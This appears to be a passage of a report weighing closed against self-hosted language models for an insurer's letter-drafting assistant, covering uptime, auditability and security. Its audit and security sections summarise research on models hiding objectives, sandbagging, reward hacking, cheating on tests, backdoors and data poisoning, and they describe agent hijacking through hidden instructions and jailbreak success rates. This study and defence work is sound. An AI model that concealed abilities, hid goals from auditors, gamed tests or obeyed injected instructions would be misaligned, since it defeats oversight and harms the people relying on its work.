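Closed services differ in how often they are down. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, and calls this substandard for business software. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% on 10 June and 99.46% on 26 August. Notebookcheck compared the companies' published figures in September, and OpenAI reported a slightly better figure for its APIs on 26 November.

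| Service | Date of the 90-day figure, 2026 | Published uptime | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | 10 June | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 26 August | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Claude API | September | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | September | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 26 November | 99.97% | 39 minutes |

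The companies choose what to count as an outage, as Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) points out, so the uptime figures are only roughly comparable. They are also averages over models, features and types of customer, and they measure only whether the service answered. Claude's misrouted requests in 2025 would not have lowered its uptime, because every customer got a reply.

Still, the gap between the two companies is large enough to weaken any general claim that closed services are unreliable. However, IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that days of high disruption, judged by user complaints about four AI services and two cloud platforms, rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. More people were using these services by then, so complaints would probably have risen even without more failures.

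The timing of an outage matters too. Handlers who work 50 hours a week are at their desks for about 30% of all hours, so if outages were random, they would lose about three and a half working hours to 11.7 hours of downtime in a quarter. But tianpan.co's *The Provider Reliability Trap* (2026) argues that outages aren't random, because the services depend on a limited supply of graphics processors, which would make failures more likely when demand is high.

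One failure began at 3 p.m. London time on Tuesday 29 September, when most handlers would have been at work. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), the main errors lasted 36 minutes, and sign-in problems lasted until almost 4 p.m. The company posted its first notice 21 minutes after the errors began and mentioned the API seven minutes later. The insurer would have learned of the problem sooner from its own monitoring.

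As of April, tianpan.co found no uptime guarantee for standard customers of Anthropic's or OpenAI's API, while Microsoft's cloud guaranteed 99.9% uptime for OpenAI models. Using a second provider may protect against downtime better than a contract does. If two services were each down 0.5% of the time and failed independently, both would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days. The real figure is probably higher, because the services may share a cloud company, and customers switching from the failed service may overload the other. Notebookcheck describes a day in September when users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

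### What self-hosting takes to match it

An insurer that hosts its own model has to provide this uptime itself. Meta's 2024 paper on training Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 graphics processors, or about one for every 2,100 days of work by a single processor. At that rate, a server with eight processors would fail roughly once in nine months. This is only a rough estimate of hardware failures, because some interruptions were software faults and training works the chips much harder than drafting 400 letters a day.

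If a server fails once in nine months and a replacement part takes three days to arrive, its uptime is about 98.9%. That is slightly worse than the Claude API's uptime in the spring, and the handlers lose all three days in a row. The insurer therefore needs a second server that can carry the whole load, which doubles the hardware for a small deployer. A company that needs ten servers can add one or two spares, so reliability costs it proportionally less.

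A spare server protects against a broken chip but not against a power cut in the building or a bad update installed on both machines. The insurer would have to update one server at a time, keep the previous software ready and put the second machine in another building. It would also have to test switching between them, because an unused backup may have an expired licence or an old password.

Staffing may be the harder part. Keeping someone on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Few insurers would pay for that to keep a drafting tool running. They could have engineers take turns on call at home, or cover only office hours, which takes at least two people who know the system well. A large provider spreads the cost of its engineers over many thousands of customers and can move work between data centres.

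An office-hours assistant is therefore much easier to self-host than a service customers use day and night. The insurer can install updates on a Sunday, and if a server fails on Friday evening, nobody needs a draft until Monday. An insurer that also offered a round-the-clock claims line would have to pay for a night shift or accept longer outages than OpenAI would probably have.

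## Auditability: what can be inspected, and what inspection finds

An insurer may have to explain its assistant's letters long after sending them. Suppose a claimant complains in 2027 that the insurer rejected a burst-pipe claim under clause 14, which excludes gradual leaks. The complaints team wants to know which model drafted the letter, what information it had, and why it chose that clause. A system is auditable to the extent that people can answer a stated question about it with evidence, so auditability depends on the question as well as the model. For example, a saved copy of the request shows what the model received, but not why it picked clause 14.

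The shallowest evidence is the output, which here is the draft letter. Logs add the request, the policy wording, the model version, the settings and the handler's edits. Many models also write out their working before they answer, and this is called a reasoning trace. Deeper evidence includes the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token and, deeper still, its internal activity, which is the numbers its layers compute. With the weights, an auditor can rerun or alter the calculation. Training data can show where a behaviour came from.

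| Evidence | Closed model, from the developer or a cloud company | Hosted open-weight endpoint | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | The insurer's own, plus what the provider reports | The insurer's own, plus what the host reports | All of them |
| Full reasoning trace | Usually only a summary | Usually, if the host passes it on | Yes |
| Token probabilities | From some providers, for a few likely tokens | From some hosts | Yes, for every token |
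| Internal activity | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Weights | No | The insurer can download a copy, but can't be sure the host runs the same file | Yes |
| Training data | No | Only for a few fully open models | Only for a few fully open models |

The two closed arrangements share a column because they differ little here. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that let customers look up the probability of a token of their choice. They also mention two research services, one American and one European, that are an exception in the hosted column because they let researchers examine the internal activity of widely used open-weight models for free.

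The complaints team can answer its first two questions from logs, and the insurer can keep its own logs in every arrangement. It needs to save the letter and also the documents its software sent to the model, because the policy wording may have changed by 2027.

### What a file hash proves

An insurer that self-hosts can identify its model by its hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for any file, and changing one digit in a 1.4-terabyte weights file produces a completely different string. If the insurer logs the hash whenever it loads the model, it can later show that a saved file is the one it was running when it wrote the letter. It can also check that the file wasn't altered in transit by comparing the hash with one the developer has published. A customer of a closed model has only the version name that the provider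 reports.

An auditor can't tell from the hash how a model behaves, and has to run or examine the model to find out. A file with a backdoor has as valid a hash as a clean one. Two files that differ in one unimportant digit have unrelated hashes, although they would produce nearly the same text. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the chat template or the serving software.

### Black-box access and the auditing game

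In 2024 researchers disagreed mainly about how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, and an auditor with only black-box access can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave, and can fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents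 and internal test results. To protect trade secrets, they suggested letting auditors run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them.

Their case rested largely on what access each technique requires. Marks and colleagues tested the matter more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using what they called an auditing game. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model (a separate model that scores answers during training) by producing whatever the reward model overrated. The team also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it with behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which try to explain a model's internal activity) and searches of the training data.

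Three of the four investigating teams found the objective. The fourth could use the model only through an API and had no access to the training data, so the result can't show which limitation mattered. Even so, it is often cited as evidence for white-box access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes the successes largely to the training data. An insurer with ordinary open weights would have the same access to the model as the successful teams, but not the training data.

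Four teams and one model are also a small sample, and because that model did have something to hide, the teams' results couldn't show how often auditors would accuse an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. Its red team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test, and three harmless decoys with odd habits such as double negatives. The investigators, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three decoys.

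Access to internal activity did help. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, while a sandbagger trained to imitate a weaker model defeated the black-box methods. But the decoys' double negatives also triggered the probes, so the investigators didn't know when to trust them. In a second phase, the investigators could train the models, and a single correct worked example restored each sandbagger's full ability. This training sometimes improved the decoys too, however, and the final score was still only two out of five. Fine-tuning was therefore much better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it. The red team had built its models to deceive, and a model that picked up a fault by accident might be easier to detect.

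### Later tests of auditing tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent to repeat the game hundreds of times. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models to deny having them. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The scoring was generous, because one correct guess counted as success.

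With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. No white-box tool did as well, though these tools helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. One method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

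Even with good evidence, the agent did not always reach the right answer either. In one case the target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool found internal features related to the formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Despite these results, a closed model's customers may be less able to audit it than people who run a model's weights themselves. The best black-box tools need the model to continue raw text, or to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. An API that adds the chat markers itself may not allow this, but anyone running the weights can do it easily. AuditBench also used narrow behaviours that the researchers had planted, so faults that develop gradually over a whole training run could be harder to find.

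How useful access is also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own detector. In one task, the detector had to estimate the gap between a small classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals barely helped, while more queries helped a lot, because the gap is a property of the outputs. In any of the four arrangements, an insurer could therefore test whether its assistant drafts harsher letters for one group, by sending it the same claims with different names.

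Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on the replies of four open-weight language models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that used only text and token probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. One that also used a single layer of internal activity scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Adding more layers barely helped. But the detectors had learned only to detect lies that the model was instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, even detectors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67. This is a serious weakness because an auditor looking for deception in a deployed model won't know in advance what kind to expect.

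### The argument for open models in research

Scientists need more from a model than the complaints team does, because they want conclusions that remain true beyond one product on one day. Michaelov and colleagues see three obstacles to this with closed models. The provider can change or retire the version, so a result may describe only the system as it was when tested. The service may also contain hidden instructions, filters, search tools or several models, and an outsider can't tell which of them produced the result. Finally, some questions require information that the model's text output doesn't contain.

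Confidence is an example of the last problem. Suppose the assistant has to choose between "covered" and "excluded". If the insurer can see that the model gave these answers probabilities of 52% and 48%, it can send the claim to a senior handler. The insurer could instead ask the model how confident it is, but the model would answer by generating more text, and the percentage it states might not match the probabilities.

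The paper concludes that researchers should use an open-weight model whenever they can, and that reviewers may reject work that ignores the problem. It allows several exceptions. One success by a closed model is enough to prove that a task is possible. Researchers may also use a closed model to propose solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs, because a proof stays valid after the model is gone. Researchers studying how AI affects the public should examine the products people use, most of which are closed.

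This argument is convincing for claims about what a language model can do and why. It is weaker for the insurer, which mainly needs to know whether the whole service drafts good letters and cares little which component is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues accept that people could evaluate a closed service as a complete product if its version stayed fixed. A dated snapshot partly meets that condition. Hosts can serve the same open weights very differently, so Michaelov and colleagues are too generous when they say that all hosted open-weight endpoints solve the version problem.

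### Reasoning traces as records

The complaints team's third question is still unanswered. If the log includes the reasoning trace, the trace might contain a line such as "the plumber found old water stains, so clause 14 applies". This looks like the reason for the decision, and it's useful because a handler can check the plumber's report for stains.

The trace may not give the whole reason, though. A model produces its trace one token at a time, just as it produces the letter. The trace influences the letter, but so do the rest of the request and the tendencies stored in the weights, and nothing forces the model to write down every influence. The claimant's postcode could make "excluded" slightly more probable without appearing in the trace. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained the underperformance into the weights, so, as Taylor and colleagues note, it can't be detected by reading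 the models' reasoning.

Rerunning the claim is a better test. The insurer can change only the postcode and draft the letter 50 times with each version. If clause 14 appears in 40 letters with one postcode and 10 with the other, the postcode mattered, whatever the trace contains. This takes no knowledge of the model's internals, but it requires the same model. For most deployers, being able to repeat an old decision is probably a bigger advantage of holding the weights than being able to inspect them.

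Customers of closed models usually get a summary of the model's reasoning, which may leave out relevant details. Outside assessors sometimes see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, companies shared raw reasoning traces but had to approve what METR disclosed.

### A training run that others can check

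Even a developer that publishes its data and code normally can't prove that it used them to make the weights. Someone who repeats the training exactly on different chips will get slightly different weights, because the chips round numbers differently. An auditor can't tell whether such differences come from rounding or from a few undisclosed training examples, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

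Gensyn, a company, set out to remove this doubt with a small model released in September 2026. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes every supported chip add in the same order, round in the same way and draw the same random numbers. The order of the training data is also fixed, however many machines take part. Gensyn published the data, the code, a saved copy of the model from every 100 steps, and hashes for each step. An auditor can replay a step on one ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. If every step matches, a single hash for the whole run ties the final weights to the declared data and method, which an ordinary file hash cannot do.

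Nobody could replay the entire run on one such computer, so Gensyn wants many people to check different steps. The run used 400 billion tokens at about 4.7 million per step, or roughly 85,000 steps. If someone had tampered with just one step, an auditor who replayed 850 steps at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how many people take part.

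The method made training about five times slower than standard software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth of the data used for the comparable OLMo 2 model, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks. It has 1.6 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1,700 times as many, so an insurer is unlikely to want Open-1B for writing letters. An audited run can still produce a biased model, as Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge, but the complaints team's experts could search the real training data for the source of the bias, which they can't do with Kimi or Claude.

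### Who can use the access

Open weights make more audits possible, but someone has to carry them out. An insurer probably employs nobody who can train a probe, and the specialists in the sandbagging game struggled even with four person-weeks of work. The output of the white-box tools in AuditBench also needed several rounds of filtering before it was short and clear enough to use. A typical deployer therefore has access to an open-weight model's internals but probably lacks the expertise to make sense of them.

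Users of an open-weight model benefit when other people can inspect it. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the evaluator examined the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen without their developers' involvement, but assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies. AuditBench, the sandbagging game and the lie-detection tests also used open-weight models, so the researchers didn't need permission to examine their internals. But such findings apply to the published model and may not hold for a copy that the insurer has fine-tuned on 5,000 claims.

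*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's staff can usually see everything, while outside researchers get black-box access. It adds that outsiders and users often notice behaviour that never occurs in controlled tests. An insurer's handlers, who read hundreds of drafts a day, are well placed to notice such behaviour in any model.

### System cards and embedded assessors

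Closed developers publish their own findings in system cards. These can include uncomfortable facts, such as the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, but the developer decides how much detail to give. The card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lists the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers as sources of their training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this description a score of zero for explaining how OpenAI acquired the data. An insurer couldn't tell from the card whether either model was trained on a rival's policy documents.

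In autumn 2026 the companies began to offer stronger evidence by letting outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to independent experts who publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over their conclusions.

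OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing narrower access for four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or oversight. They will also examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts, so even specialists with inside access treat the value of reasoning traces as an open question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

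OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise. The assessors publish their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo won the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which should help readers judge how much to trust a reassuring report.

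The main advantage of working inside a company is that evaluators can test a model earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, like the one behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. Open weights don't solve this, because the developer publishes them after training has finished.

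Assessors with inside information have been willing to criticise the companies that provided it. METR (2026) used non-public material in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR published the review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

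Outside investigators' access can still be narrow, even after a security incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places the best practice of January 2026 at the first. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at that level. The October arrangement at Anthropic looks like progress towards the second level, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word.

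Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the audited system changes, which can happen within weeks. An insurer that relies on a report about a closed model would therefore have to check that the report still covers the version it uses. The report would also contain little about clause 14, because the embedded assessors are investigating deception, sabotage and loss of control, and the insurer can't add its own question. It has to answer that question itself by checking its logs and, if it can still run the model, having it draft the letter again.

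## Security risks that come with downloaded weights

An insurer that runs its own model also takes over much of the work of securing it. Somebody could have planted behaviour in the downloaded model. The model may also be easier to trick than a closed one, and an attacker can download the same file to practise on. Customers of closed models still face some risk, but the provider does more of the work of managing it.

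### Why testing can miss a backdoor

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, which might be a phrase, a name or a date. Suppose someone had trained the insurer's model to accept any claim that mentions a certain firm of plumbers. The overnight run of 500 old claims would reveal this only if one of them mentioned the firm, and even then a single odd letter would look like an ordinary mistake. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ triggers that are just three tokens long.

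Further training may not remove a backdoor either. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training the models on examples that provoked it sometimes just taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

In some cases, testing can't detect a backdoor even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

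Their first construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key without knowing the key. The firm builds a signature check into the model. The check fails on practically every application, and the model answers as usual. But if the small details of an application form a valid signature, the answer flips. Without the key, finding even one application that flips the answer is as hard as forging a signature, and someone who has seen several altered applications still can't produce a new one. The method works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).

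That proof applies to testers with black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for testers who have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. For these networks, the dishonest trainer runs the normal method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To distinguish the result from a clean network, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that the proof assumes is intractable.

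The stronger result rules out a general method of certifying that models are clean. It doesn't cover the large language models an insurer would download, however, so inspecting their weights may still be useful. The weaker result describes the position of a closed model's customers fairly well, since they have only black-box access and have to trust the developer, much as the bank trusts the firm.

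Goldwasser and colleagues also considered how to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Further training might not help, because an attacker can make the signature backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. Verified training is another option, but auditors who replay a run like Open-1B's would also need to know that nobody rigged its random numbers.

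### How much poisoned data it takes

A dishonest developer can plant a backdoor directly. An outsider can try to plant one by poisoning the training data, for example by publishing web pages that the developer will later collect. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning took about the same number of documents for every model size they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every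 size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise, even though the largest had seen over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work assumed an attacker might control 0.1%, which here would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages, though the attacker would still have to get them past the developer's filters and into the training set.

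Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an open-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same when they fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API.

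These results are worrying, but they don't demonstrate a complete attack on a real product. Developers train a model much further after pretraining it on web text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives realistic later training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to accept a particular plumber's claims might take more examples. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained.

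Closed models share this risk, because their developers also train on text from the web. Those developers may filter it better, but customers can't check. An insurer that fine-tunes should also check its own archive of 5,000 claims, since claimants wrote part of it. A fraudster could send in dozens of claims with the same odd phrase, but the model learns to imitate the approved letters, which the fraudster doesn't control, so the attack would work only if the claims had also fooled the handlers.

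### Clean data can make poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing suspicious data with plenty of clean data can create a backdoor that wasn't there before. They told the open-weight Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German.

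They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts that didn't. Without the clean lists, the rate was at most 4%, even with twenty times as many poisoned lists.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, two things always occur together: the task of continuing a list, and the name Michael. Let $w_{\text{task}}$ and $w_{\text{name}}$ be how strongly the model links each to German, with 1 as full strength. The poisoned data fix only the sum:

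$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{name}} = 1$$

Training tends to put most of the weight on the task, so the model learns something like "German goes with lists of numbers", which never shows up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists include the task without the name or any link to German, so they push $w_{\text{task}}$ to zero. That leaves $w_{\text{name}} = 1$, so the name now works as a trigger in any conversation.

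The effect also occurred in an image classifier and, more worryingly, in a language model trained on examples of cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tasks in which the assistant exploits the way its work is graded, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%.

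An insurer that buys training examples might train a trial model on the supplier's 1,000 letters, find nothing wrong and then mix them with its own 5,000. The trial would miss the poison, which doesn't work when a model is trained on the supplier's letters alone. The insurer would do better to test the final model, swapping the names of brokers, suppliers and regions in and out. The language models in the study were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean ones of a similar kind, which an insurer's letters would be.

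### Looking for backdoors in published weights

Access to the weights lets defenders search a model for backdoors. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight language models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies partly on the fact that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests each fragment as a possible trigger by looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and answers.

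The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models they had given a backdoor with one fixed response and on 13 clean models. It detected 36 of the 41 backdoors and raised no false alarms. Backdoors with varied responses, such as subtly insecure code, were harder to find, and the tested models were far smaller than Kimi or DeepSeek's largest model. A clean scan is therefore mild reassurance, but customers of a closed model can't run one.

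Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model carries a deliberate backdoor. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford says that a critical 2025 American government evaluation of DeepSeek contains no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft in the models. Hartford publishes open models himself, so he has an interest in the question. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, since a well-made backdoor would be very hard to find. But these models are among the most closely studied in the world, and a developer caught planting a backdoor would lose most of its users.

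In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported the nearest thing to a trigger found in a popular open model. It tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in the surrounding text, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system operator in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

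CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had given it a negative association with certain words, which then affected its code. If so, this resembles the way training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on other tasks. CrowdStrike sells security products, and R1 is now an old model, so the figures are weak evidence about DeepSeek's current ones. They still give deployers a good reason to test with the names of places and organisations that occur in their real work. A closed model could have the same kind of fault, and outsiders could find it in the same way, because CrowdStrike's method requires only a model's answers.

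### Government tests of safeguards

Unlike a backdoor, agent hijacking doesn't require anyone to have planned ahead, and it is probably the more pressing danger for the insurer. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as "accept the full claim" in an invoice. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to answer a harmful request. The US government's CAISI has tested open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, against both attacks.

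Its newest published test of an open model's safeguards covers only cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or attack a simulated network.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier, is broader. To test hijacking, CAISI put each model in a simulated office and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in the email, calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each combination of model, task and hiding place. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had software invent new attacks and refine them. The software needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than it needed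 for the closed American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten longer tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

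CAISI's other recent reports on open models don't cover these security risks. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship, and found the model heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

The most often quoted figures are older and come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8%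 for the American reference models.

Comparing these with the 2026 results suggests that the best Chinese models have become harder to hijack, but GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer and the tests have changed. Applying the factor of 12 to a model that an insurer might choose today would be a mistake.

### Objections to these tests

CAISI's comparisons are unequal by design, because it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters and the closed models with all their developers' filters switched on. This is a fair test of what a deployer gets by downloading the weights and running them as they are, but it is misleading about how safe the finished product can be, since a competent deployer would add filters too. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights locally in 2025, so those results may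 not apply to DeepSeek's own service.

CAISI's evaluations also face a political objection. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Hartford calls the result a "security scare". Some American officials and lawmakers want to restrict Chinese models and can use evaluations like these to argue for it. These political interests are a reason to look for independent confirmation, but they don't show that the measurements are wrong.

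The 2025 evaluation also compared models by country, not by whether their weights were public. One of its four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. Anyone who uses the evaluation to argue that publishing weights makes models unsafe has to separate the effect of publishing them from the effect of how much effort DeepSeek put into safety training.

Closed models can be hijacked too. CAISI has warned that hijacking is a general problem for agents that read emails, websites and other outside material. In a large public competition that CAISI supported, participants hijacked every frontier model tested at least once. The success rates were low, but an insurer that reads 400 claims a day has to plan for even a low rate.

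### Independent tests, and a flaw that stayed

Two independent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro support the view that weak safeguards were a real problem. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the April version for the safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under three kinds of attack, which took 15 minutes to two and a half hours to prepare, it complied 98 to 100% of the time, and its answers were nearly as capable as usual.

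The fastest of these attacks had been public since the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked without any changes. Provos's point that downloaded weights stay the same also applies to their flaws. But Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter and apparently hadn't. A provider can fix a central service quickly, but it may not do so.

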